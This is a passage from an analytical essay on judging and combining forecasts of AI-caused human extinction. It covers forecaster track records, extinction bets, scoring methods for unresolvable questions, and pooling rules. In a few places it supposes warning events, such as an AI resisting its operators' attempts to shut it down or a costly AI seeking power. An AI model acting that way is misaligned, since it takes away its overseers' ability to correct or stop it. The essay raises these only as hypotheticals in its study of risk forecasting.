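The skills may be unrelated, but the test was too weak to rule out a modest link. Suppose better judges do give lower probabilities of extinction, with a correlation of −0.3, and luck accounts for three quarters of the variation in scores on 38 questions. The correlation in the data would then be about −0.15, and a study with 169 participants would have only an even chance of detecting it.

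Because the superforecasters were so wrong about the speed of AI, they should raise their risk estimates somewhat. The Institute's later panel of experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe about five times higher if progress is rapid than if it is slow. As a rough illustration, if the same ratio applied to the superforecasters and they had given rapid progress a 10% chance, becoming certain of it would raise their estimate from 0.38% to about 1.4%. That is still less than half of the experts' 3%, so the two groups disagree about more than the speed of AI.

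### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

The tournament's resolved questions covered less than three years, and extinction estimates usually run to 2100. Longer tests are scarce because few people wrote down probabilities decades ago. But in 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about secessions and border changes. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) scored the answers in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, after the last deadline passed in 2022.

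The specialists were clearly better on nuclear weapons, with an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for everyone else. Both groups were well calibrated, and nearly all of the difference came from resolution (0.046 against 0.023). The specialists were better at identifying India, Pakistan and North Korea without also giving high probabilities to many other countries. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

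On questions about borders, the specialists had no advantage (0.097 against 0.092), and everyone's accuracy fell about two and a half times as fast with more distant deadlines.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how well each subject is understood. Building a bomb takes particular materials and skills, which a specialist can look for, while nobody has equally firm principles for predicting when a province will secede. Predicting human extinction from AI is more like predicting border changes in this respect, because researchers understand how to train larger models but have no settled theory of when people would lose control of one.

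The evidence is thin. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, they spent about a minute on each country, and the researchers deliberately chose slow-moving subjects so that participants had a reasonable chance of doing well. A more important limitation here is that participants could answer only in steps of 10%, and were told to round down to zero if they thought the chance was closer to zero than to 10%. About 65% of the answers were zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can distinguish 4% from 0.1%, which is the kind of gap that separates people's estimates of AI risk.

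The 1997 participants also forecast nuclear war, the study's closest question to an existential one. On average, the proliferation specialists gave an 11% chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 25 years, and the other participants gave 18%. Nobody did, so the specialists scored better. But that outcome was 89% likely if the specialists were right and 82% likely if the others were, so it favours the specialists by a factor of only 1.09. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse (0.85 against 0.73). Tetlock and colleagues admit that a single nuclear war at the wrong moment would have ruined the best forecasters' records.

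Nobody can work out the right probability from one run of history, either. Tetlock and colleagues note that the yearly risk of nuclear war might have been 5%, or a billion times smaller. At 5% a year, the world had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war, so the fact that it did does not rule out a risk that high.

One of their tests checks whether a person's estimates for different periods are consistent, so it doesn't depend on what happened. A person who gives 20% for the next five years, and thinks the risk is constant, should give 36% for ten years and 67% for twenty-five. Most participants raised their estimates too little as the period grew. The proliferation specialists came closest to the constant-risk formula and were also the more accurate group on their subject. An interviewer could run the same check on anyone with a p(doom) by asking for separate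 estimates for 2030, 2050 and 2100. People who expect the risk to change over time would have good reason to depart from the formula, but they could explain that in the interview.

### Who was right about AI

Forecasts about AI itself should be more relevant than forecasts about borders, and many can now be checked. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of these forecasts with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public expected the slowest progress and were the least accurate. AI experts were more accurate but also underestimated the pace, while company leaders somewhat overestimated it. Someone who expected what company leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well.

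Todd includes his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. In September 2026, AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%.

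Not every forecast underestimated the pace of progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a group whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, almost exactly right. The group was also fairly close on tests of computer use and programming. Its only large error was on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was 20 percentage points too low. Todd chose which forecasts to look back on, and many of them depended on whether AI would keep to the faster trend of 2024 or fall back to the older one. He says he was unsure about this in early 2025 and often guessed halfway between. Anyone who judged it correctly would have looked very accurate on a dozen questions.

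Todd also found that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Their recent failures were in predicting what AI could do, but an extinction estimate also depends on predicting its effects on the world, where they have been more accurate.

*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating forecasts as probabilities makes people accountable, because everyone can see who is consistently accurate about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted past AI milestones well will probably predict later ones well too, but they don't accept that this record is a reason to put more trust in the person's extinction estimate.

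One compromise is to trust a forecaster's record for the parts of the estimate it covers. Carlsmith's first premise, that people will be able to build very capable AI agents, is a forecast of progress, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks is a reason to give weight to someone's probability for it. His fifth premise, that such systems would permanently disempower nearly everyone, has little to do with benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that it wants to identify the panel members who were most accurate about AI progress and see what they believe about other topics. Their views on each premise would be more informative than their overall p(doom).

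### Smaller harms

Forecasts of disasters that most people would survive can test experts' judgements about harm, which benchmarks can't. A good candidate is the expert panel's forecast of an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, experts also thought that if such an event ever happens, there is a 50% chance it will happen by 2035. Together, these estimates imply about a 31% chance by 2035.

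Suppose someone gives extinction a 10% chance. They think the smaller disaster has a 60% chance of happening by 2035 if the world is heading for extinction and a 28% chance if it isn't, which gives a weighted average equal to the panel's 31%. If the disaster happens, their estimate of extinction should rise to about 19%. If it doesn't, their estimate should fall to about 6%. A sceptic who starts at 0.1% with the same expectations would move to about 0.2% or 0.06%. Either outcome would change both people's estimates considerably, but the estimates would still differ by a factor of about 100.

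It would be even less help in deciding which group of forecasters to believe. Experts and superforecasters both think the event is more likely than not, so if it happens, both groups can say they expected it.

The cause of the disaster also matters. Forecasters most often expected it to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. A power cut caused by faulty code would provide little evidence about whether people can keep control of a superintelligence, much less than the same power cut caused by an AI that was resisting its operators' attempts to shut it down.

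Forecasts of cybercrime losses can be checked every year. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses in 2025. The median expert expects $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the corresponding forecasts are $46 billion and $70 billion. Comparing these forecasts with recorded losses can show whether forecasters are good at predicting how much damage AI progress causes. Fraud is very different from extinction, but forecasters who are repeatedly wrong about how much harm a given amount of progress does should trust their estimates of larger harms less.

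The panel also gave a 50% chance that US, British or European authorities would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. People who expect disaster often assume that governments will act too late, so an early restriction would be evidence against part of their case. Soon after the survey closed in June 2026, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the question covers only initial releases, and the company had already released both models. A forecaster who predicted that the government would intervene that month could still lose points.

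### What 2030 will settle

The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament falls due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this 1% and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 0.99 to 0.91, or about 1.09 to 1. The question can therefore embarrass the superforecasters but can hardly vindicate them. (It is also unusually easy to resolve, though at the price of depending on one man's opinion.)

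Reaching 2030 without an AI catastrophe will be even less informative, because the panel's median expert put the risk by then at 1% even if AI progress is rapid.

Other questions due that year cover spending on computer research, how many people in rich countries have or are looking for work, and how often a disease that kills at least 10,000 people will become an international emergency. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to use the full set of questions to test whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk from people who forecast badly. After three years, the two groups' views did not differ. If the best medium-term forecasters eventually agree on a figure near 3%, or near 0.4%, outsiders will have a reason to lean towards it. That reason will be stronger if those forecasters also agree on both how harm spreads and how fast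 AI improves.

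## Can forecasters be rewarded for honest answers to a question that may never be settled?

Forecasters can be paid for accuracy on questions about benchmarks or wars because the outcome eventually becomes known, and a proper scoring rule gives them the highest expected payment when they report the probabilities they actually believe. A correct forecast of extinction couldn't be rewarded this way, because no one would be alive to collect the payment.

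A betting market has the same problem. Someone who gives an ordinary event a 10% chance would pay up to £10 for a contract that pays £100 if it happens. But a contract that pays £100 if AI kills everyone by 2050 is worth nothing to the buyer, who would be dead when the money was due. The seller keeps the price if humanity survives and never has to pay if it doesn't, so even a seller who expects extinction should accept £1. The price should therefore be close to zero whatever buyers and sellers believe about the risk. A speculator might pay £3 in the hope of selling for £5 after some alarming news, but that price would only reflect guesses about what other speculators will pay.

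Reversing the contract so that it pays out on survival doesn't help. A ticket that pays £100 if humanity survives until 2050 should cost the same as a savings account that will hold £100 on that date, because neither is of any use to its owner if humanity goes extinct first. This holds whether people put the chance of extinction at 0% or 50%. Fear of extinction should, however, make people keener to have money now than later.

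### Paying the pessimist first

In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in a bet that relies on this (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky will owe Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if misaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface.

For a pessimist who values money in 2030 as much as money today, this is a good deal if the chance of doom is above 50%. A pessimist who discounts the future by 3% a year would value the $200 debt at $136 today, and should accept if the chance is above about 27%.

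But an ordinary loan offers a pessimist the same advantage. The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments whether he would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended. Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to a real interest rate (the rate after inflation) of about 5.5%, so anyone who can borrow for less would do better with a bank loan, however sure they are of doom. We can infer even less about Caplan's beliefs from his side of the bet. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, an apocalypse would wipe out the benefit of those savings too, so the bet beats any investment that earns less than 5.5% after inflation, provided Yudkowsky pays. Caplan called it primarily a bet that real interest rates would stay below that level.

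Yudkowsky also warned readers not to infer too much from his bet with Caplan. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, and Yudkowsky said he wanted to use that streak to keep the world going until 2030.

A second bet is harder to explain as a cheap loan. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) describes paying Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500 plus inflation on the same date, which implies a real interest rate above 19%. Colbourn may have had other reasons to accept, though. The discussion of *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 kEUR that AI will not kill us*, which concerns a larger bet, mentions "signalling value" as part of the motive. Someone who wants to show that they are serious might accept worse odds than their beliefs justify.

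Caplan adds that anyone who took the danger seriously would obviously borrow heavily to enjoy their final years, and that he has never met an AI pessimist who was doing so. This is a fair challenge to someone who puts the risk at 99%. But someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10% over ten years would still see a 90% chance of having to repay the debt.

### What interest rates could reveal

If many people feared extinction, interest rates in general should rise. Savers would want a higher return on money they might not live to spend, and borrowers would want larger loans. Suppose savers require a real return of 2% a year when they feel safe, and then come to believe that everyone has a chance *q* of dying each year. The rate *r* that would keep them saving is given by

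(1 + *r*) × (1 − *q*) = 1.02.

A 10% risk over ten years would raise *r* to about 3.1%, and a 50% risk over three years would raise it to about 28%. Savers in rich countries earn far less than that, so the people who hold most of the money evidently don't expect to die that soon. But rates can move by one percentage point for ordinary reasons, such as government borrowing, so we can't infer from them whether investors believe in a 10% risk.

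High interest rates would also be ambiguous, because people who expect AI to make them rich have less reason to save, and this would push rates up just as fear does. A small group of pessimists also can't move the market much, even if they are right, because lenders limit how much they can borrow.

*Betting on AI risk* discusses the economist Tyler Cowen's question of why people with strong beliefs about AI risk don't act on them in the market. One common answer is that they did, and got rich, by buying Nvidia shares. But those shares are a bet that AI will be powerful, and they reward only shareholders who survive it. The other answer is that markets can't price an event that nobody can foresee, in which case calm markets are weak evidence that AI is safe.

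### Predicting the other team

Forecasters can also earn money by predicting each other's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose splitting people with strong forecasting records into two teams that can't communicate with each other. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast and earns more the closer they get. If you expect the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, your best guess at its median is your own best guess at the truth. *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls this answer a Schelling point, one that people choose because they expect others to choose it. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommended the method for existential risks, and the 2022 tournament used it for its long-run questions.

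Forecasters rewarded for agreeing with each other could converge on a wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine that Anna, Bob and Charlie must forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize only if they agree. They can say zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers wins if all three choose it, so nobody gains by working harder if the other two are going to say zero.

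The lazy answers stop working if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, the prize is worth the effort, and each expects that anyone who does the work will get the same answer. The last condition is doubtful for AI extinction. The sceptics and the concerned participants did a lot of work and argued for eight weeks, but the sceptics still finished at 0.12% and the concerned participants at 20%.

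Reciprocal scoring can also discourage people from using what they know. If you have read an obscure report that the other team hasn't seen, you will score better by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues suggest using large teams. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the report, there is only a 0.5% chance that all miss it. But outsiders can't come across an AI company's confidential test results, and anyone who had seen them would still have to persuade enough teammates to move the median. Hubinger's inside knowledge is one of the best reasons to listen to him, but it would help him little in such a contest.

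### The tests on short-run and Covid questions

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions about subjects such as Covid cases, the weather and oil prices, all due to be settled within a month. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the third could win them only by lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which covered the whole range of outcomes that people thought possible, the group rewarded for accuracy did slightly better than the group rewarded for matching the panel.

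A year earlier, in the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accomplished forecasters had used the method to estimate how many Americans would die of Covid-19 that year, both as things stood and under 13 policies or combinations of policies. Nobody could check most of these answers, because the government would not adopt each policy in turn while holding everything else constant. The teams ranked the policies very similarly, with a correlation of 0.83. Both expected a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, which they put at more than 40,000.

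Their forecasts of total deaths could be checked, and they were much too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but the actual figure was nearly 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, but there were nearly 317,000 deaths in the first nine months alone. The forecasters may still have ranked the policies well, but we can't conclude that from their agreement.

Most of the forecasters seem to have been honest. Of the 19 who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported what they believed. The other seven said their reports had sometimes differed from their beliefs, by 15% on average.

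### Answers that are surprisingly common

The psychologist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004. Each person gives their own answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted get a high score.

Suppose a survey asks AI researchers whether the risk of extinction is above 1%. Thirty per cent say yes, but the average prediction was that 20% would. Yes is surprisingly common, so it scores ln(30/20), or about 0.41, while no scores ln(70/80), or about −0.13. The minority answer wins. (People also earn points for accurate predictions.)

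Forecasters can expect honest answers to score well because people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose researchers who privately think the answer is yes expect 34% of their colleagues to say yes, while those who think it is no expect only 14% to say yes. A researcher in the first group thinks the average prediction for yes will be only about 21%, because colleagues who think no will predict 14%. A researcher in the second group expects 86% to say no, but thinks the average prediction for no will be about 83%, because colleagues who think yes will predict only 66%. Each therefore expects their honest answer to be more common than predicted.

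This could help with the suspicion that some people state a high p(doom) to show commitment to a cause. Karger and colleagues cite a 2017 study in which Prelec's method made answers to online surveys more honest. The survey would have to be anonymous, though, because otherwise respondents could easily care more about their reputation among colleagues than about a small prize. Honest answers can also be wrong, and if every researcher had made the same mistake about AI, the method would still reward them for answers based on it.

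### Letting the last forecaster decide

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that closes without waiting for the event. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast, the market has a small chance of closing. The last forecaster's probability then stands in for the outcome, because that person has seen the most information. Earlier forecasters earn money if they moved the market towards this final figure and lose money if they moved it away.

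For example, suppose you raise the market's probability from 5% to 8%. With the logarithmic score that Srinivasan and colleagues use, you gain about 0.018 points if the last forecaster says 10%, and lose about 0.017 if they say 3%.

The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, because they could otherwise profit by misleading whoever came next. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which someone who believes the probability is 49% reports 99%. If the next forecaster knows little, trusts the report and closes the market near 99%, the liar's penalty falls from 0.693 to 0.055. If enough well-informed people forecast between the liar and the market's close, their evidence would outweigh the lie.

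Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then the best strategy if everyone else is honest. But they assume all the forecasters started with the same probabilities and each has independent evidence. Yudkowsky and Huang plainly didn't start with the same probabilities, and many people who forecast AI risk have read the same arguments. Srinivasan and colleagues had not yet tested the market on real people.

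*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) casts doubt on a simpler version, in which an ordinary market settles at its own final price. Such a market is a bubble, because nothing outside it ties the price to the truth. One group of researchers settled a market on scientific replications this way when the replications took too long. But the traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their behaviour shows little about how people would trade if they knew the rule in advance.

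### A published number can replace the evidence

All three methods compare people with their peers, so none can correct a mistake that the whole group shares. Reciprocal scoring and self-resolving markets also directly reward people for matching others, which is a problem if the others have little evidence.

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that reciprocal scoring assumes that working harder brings forecasters closer to the truth, and that forecasters have no better way to predict others' answers than to seek the truth. They doubt the first assumption for AI extinction because so little evidence exists. The second became doubtful once the medians from the 2022 tournament were published. A superforecaster in a new tournament can start from the published 0.38%, adjust it slightly and expect others to do the same. Answers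 might then converge without anyone learning anything about AI.

Karger and colleagues' own model shows how strong this effect could be. In it, a forecaster cares about being right and about winning the prize, and reports a weighted average of their own estimate and the forecast they expect from others. The model assumes that forecasters have only their own research to go on, so the two numbers are the same. They differ if a forecaster privately believes 10% but expects others to stay near a published 0.4%. That forecaster reports 5.2% if truth and the prize matter equally, and about 1.4% if the prize matters nine times as much. Karger and colleagues recommend large prizes to encourage effort, but once a median is public, a larger prize also gives forecasters more reason to report a number close to it.

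### Questions that would change people's minds

Another approach is to find earlier events that would change people's estimates of extinction risk, and score forecasts of those events normally. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and its risks and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would change that estimate. This produced a tree in which each event leads to a new probability of extinction. The team turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions and offered $1,000 to interviewees whose ideas produced the most valuable ones.

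A question is valuable if its answer might change a person's estimate a lot and if that answer is reasonably likely. Write *p* for the person's current probability of extinction and *p*′ for the probability after a particular answer. The answer's value is

*p*′ ln(*p*′/*p*) + (1 − *p*′) ln((1 − *p*′)/(1 − *p*)).

This is how much better the person would then expect to score on the logarithmic rule by switching from *p* to *p*′. The question's value is the average of this gain for yes and no, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues divide that value by the value of learning for certain whether extinction will happen, which gives the share of the person's uncertainty that the question should remove.

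One superforecaster put extinction at 0.1% and gave a 0.5% chance that, by 2030, AI systems would be preventing many people in some country from using their money, voting, travelling, going online, or getting housing or work. If this happened, the superforecaster would raise the extinction estimate to 10%. Half of the 0.1% therefore comes from scenarios in which this happens first, and if it doesn't happen, consistency requires the estimate to fall to about 0.05%. Learning whether it happened should remove 25% of this person's uncertainty about extinction (a value of about 0.0020 out of a maximum of 0.0079).

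After a quick first round, eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated a shorter list of questions more carefully, though not everyone rated every question. For some of the highest-ranked questions, the table gives the average share of uncertainty that an answer should remove.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response barely reduces the risk | 2050 | 6.3% | not asked |
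| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or other basics | 2030 | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down a costly AI that was seeking power | 2050 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| Investment is high, but alignment looks very hard and politicians neglect safety | 2070 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence exists | 2070 | 0.4% | 14.7% |

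The ranking is fragile because the superforecaster in the example accounts for most of the 3.6% in the second row, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. The differences between individual questions were also not statistically significant. The method did find better questions than the most popular ones about AI on forecasting sites. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, the superforecasters rated the new ones about nine times as informative on average, though the popular ones had not been chosen for that purpose.

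The experts expected to learn the most from the questions that take longest to resolve. On average, they expected a question resolving by 2030 to remove 0.6% of their uncertainty, compared with 5.9% for one resolving between 2040 and 2070. The experts and superforecasters also interpreted the last event in the table differently. If no aligned general AI existed by 2070, the experts would be more worried about extinction, but the superforecasters would be slightly less worried, perhaps because there might then be no general AI at all.

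Seven of the superforecasters also considered four warning events together: the first, second and fourth in the table, and a finding by experts that an extinction-level pathogen would soon be feasible and cheap to make. By then, their average estimate of the probability of extinction was 0.94%. It would rise to about 10% if all four events happened, still below the experts' average of 17%, which didn't assume that any of the events would happen.

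An organiser can pay forecasters for accurate probabilities of these events, but not for how much they say each event would change their estimate of extinction risk. McCaslin and colleagues suggest checking, as the first questions resolve in 2030, whether forecasters change their estimates as they said they would. A forecaster who said an event would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10%, but stayed at 0.1% after it happened, would need to explain why.

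## How should differing estimates be combined, and what does the result mean?

Suppose five people estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.1%, 0.4%, 3%, 12% and 50%. Getting a single figure from these estimates requires a pooling rule, which is a formula for combining probabilities. Common rules give results ranging from 0.46% to 13.1% for these five estimates.

The mean is 13.1% and the median is 3%. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, converts each probability *p* to odds, *o* = *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root:

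pooled odds = ⁿ√(*o*₁ × *o*₂ × … × *o*ₙ).

For the five answers, this gives odds of about 1 to 36, or 2.7%. Averaging the log-odds (the logarithms of the odds) gives the same result. On the log-odds scale, 50% is zero, and 0.1% is about as far from 1% as 1% is from 9%.

Some forecasters then extremize the result, which usually means pushing it further from 50%. The formula

*p*ᵃ/(*p*ᵃ + (1 − *p*)ᵃ)

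multiplies the log-odds by *a*. If *a* is 1.5, it turns 2.7% into 0.46%. The table shows how each rule responds when one person changes their answer.

| Rule | Original five | 0.1% becomes one in a million | 50% becomes 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.1% | 13.1% | 23.1% |
| Median | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.7% | 0.7% | 15% |
| The same, extremized by 1.5 | 0.46% | 0.06% | 6.9% |

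The mean hardly changes if one person answers one in a million instead of one in a thousand. The geometric mean of odds changes so much that one very confident sceptic can cut the group's figure to a quarter. A single answer of zero, like the one Huang gave for 2030, makes it zero whatever the other four people think. If somebody else also answers 100%, the formula gives no result. Researchers who use this rule therefore have to edit such answers. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, replaced 0% and 100% with 0.1% and 99.9%.

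The choice of rule matters only when people disagree a lot. For answers of 8%, 10% and 12%, the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all about 10%.

### What each rule preserves

Mathematicians compare pooling rules by listing properties a good rule should have and checking which rules have them. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) reviews the early work, and *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) explains the main theorems.

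A rule for combining experts' probabilities has two natural requirements. If all the experts give the same probabilities, the combined probabilities should match theirs, and the combined probability of an event should depend only on the probabilities the experts give that event. If there are more than two possible outcomes, the mean (with equal or unequal weights) is the only rule that meets both requirements and always gives coherent probabilities.

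The median meets both requirements, so it must sometimes be incoherent. Suppose three people divide the future into extinction, survival without human control, and survival with it. The first gives these outcomes probabilities of 1%, 9% and 90%, the second 5%, 1% and 94%, and the third 20%, 20% and 60%. The medians are 5%, 9% and 90%, which add up to 104%.

The mean fails a different test, because its result depends on whether the estimates are averaged before or after new evidence is taken into account. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 50%, and both then see a test result that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming. They move to 3.9% and 80%, which average 42%. Averaging the original estimates first gives 25.5%, and updating that on the test result gives 58%. The second figure is higher because the update also gives more weight to the expert who thought the test result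 more likely. Dietrich and List point out that such a rule can be manipulated, since a person who controls the evidence can choose whether to release it before or after the estimates are averaged.

The geometric mean of odds gives 29% in either order. Genest proved in *A Characterization Theorem for Externally Bayesian Groups* that, under certain technical conditions, only rules of this geometric type give the same result in either order.

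With more than two outcomes, though, the geometric rule breaks the second requirement. The rule takes the geometric mean of the probabilities for each outcome, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose two experts both put extinction at 10%, but one puts survival without control at 1% and the other at 40%. The combined probability of extinction is then 12%, higher than either expert's estimate, because they disagree about survival without control.

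Therefore, only a rule that gives one person all the weight can meet all three requirements. The exception is a survey that asks a single yes-or-no question, for which the geometric mean of odds also meets them. This exception no longer applies if the survey also asks about permanent loss of control.

A fourth property is that steps all the experts consider independent stay independent in the combined estimate. None of these rules guarantees this, again unless one person gets all the weight. Suppose two experts agree that two steps towards disaster are independent, but one gives each step 10% and the other gives each step 50%. Their probabilities for both steps happening are 1% and 25%, which average 13%. Their probabilities for each step average 30%, and multiplying 30% by 30% gives only 9%. Anyone who pools estimates built from several steps, like Carlsmith's, has to decide whether to average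 the steps or the totals.

The purpose of the combined estimate can help decide which pooling rule to use. Dietrich and List think a weighted or unweighted mean is suitable if the aim is to represent the members of a group fairly, but not if the aim is to make the best use of their evidence. How forecasters are paid can also matter. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* considers a forecaster who is paid by a scoring rule and pays several experts by the same rule. The pooling rule that maximizes the forecaster's worst possible profit depends on the scoring rule. It is the mean for the Brier score and the geometric mean of odds for the logarithmic score.

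### When agreement should make a group more confident

All of these rules give 10% if everybody says 10%, but that isn't always right. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar imagine a basket that contains a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Somebody draws one at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads. Each should give a probability of 2/3 that the coin has two heads. If they saw the same toss, the pooled probability should also be 2/3. But if they saw different tosses, the coin has landed heads twice, and the pooled probability should be 4/5. The two reports are identical in both cases, so no formula that uses only the reports can get both right.

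Dietrich and List give the exact answer for people who start from the same probability and then see entirely separate evidence. With *o*₀ for the odds they started from, it amounts to

pooled odds = *o*₀ × (*o*₁/*o*₀) × (*o*₂/*o*₀) × … × (*o*ₙ/*o*₀).

The pooled probability can depend heavily on where the forecasters started. If the five forecasters saw separate evidence, their pooled probability is 62% if they all started at 1%, but about 2 in 100 million if they all started at 50%. The 1% start gives a high result because the two who ended far above 1% must have seen very strong evidence of risk.

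Extremizing is a compromise between this formula and an ordinary average. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why it might help. First, errors near the end of the scale are lopsided. If the best available estimate is 1%, a careless person can overshoot it by 49 points but can't undershoot it by more than one, so the mean, though not the median, comes out too high. Second, sensible people who know they have only part of the evidence stay closer to 50% than the evidence they have seen would suggest, which affects the median as well as the mean. The group as a whole has more of the evidence, so its estimate should be further from 50%.

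Baron and colleagues tested this on forecasts of elections and other international events in a tournament with about 2,000 participants. They used 80 questions with two possible outcomes and found the value of *a* that gave the best Brier score. For people who rated themselves as relatively expert on a question, the best value was 2.43, which improved the score of their mean forecast from 0.187 to 0.148. For the less expert, it was 3.08, which improved the score from 0.196 to 0.139, better than the experts' score. The best values for the medians were lower, at 1.78 and 2.34. Baron and colleagues chose *a* and measured the improvement on the same questions, which slightly overstates the method's benefit. *Aggregating forecasts* cites a range of 1.16 to 3.92 from another analysis.

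These corrections are large. Raising the odds to the power of 2.43 would reduce the mean of the five AI forecasts from 13.1% to 1%, but there are good reasons not to do that.

The right value of *a* varies by group and subject, and forecasters have to learn it from questions with known outcomes. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best *a* was below 1, which makes the average less extreme, presumably because the original forecasts were far too confident. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) is a study of when to do this.

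People who share most of their evidence also have less to gain from extremizing, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains. In a model by Satopää and colleagues, if each of *n* people holds a small part of the total evidence and any two of them share a fraction *λ* of what they know, the right multiplier (on a scale much like log-odds) is about

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*λ*).

If five people share no information, the multiplier is 5. It falls to 1.7 if they share half of what they know, and to 1 if they share everything. Satopää and colleagues tested the model on 44 superforecasters and 123 events. The model's Brier score was 0.123, compared with 0.128 for the geometric mean of odds and 0.132 for the ordinary mean. They also report that forecasts from teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing, since the members have already exchanged what they know. People who publish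 a p(doom) have mostly read the same public arguments, so they probably resemble those teams more than strangers with separate information.

It isn't even clear whether extremizing should raise or lower the estimate. *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016) explains that extremizing should move an estimate away from the probability people had before they saw their evidence, which need not be 50%. If the five forecasters started at 50%, an extremizing factor of 1.5 lowers their pooled 2.7% to 0.46%. If they instead started at 0.1%, because technologies hardly ever wipe out a species, and the evidence about AI brought them up to 2.7%, the same factor raises the pooled estimate to about 13%. Choosing between 0.46% and 13% requires first settling how likely extinction was before anyone looked at AI, which is the reference class problem again.

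### Why a thousand people may add little to five

Averaging does have one guarantee, which holds whatever happens. Write *x* for the outcome, 1 or 0, and *m* for the mean of the forecasts. Then

(*m* − *x*)² = average of (*p* − *x*)² − average of (*p* − *m*)².

The left side is the Brier score of the mean, and the first term on the right is the average score of the individuals. The mean always beats that average by exactly the amount of disagreement in the group. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends results of this kind to a large family of other scores.

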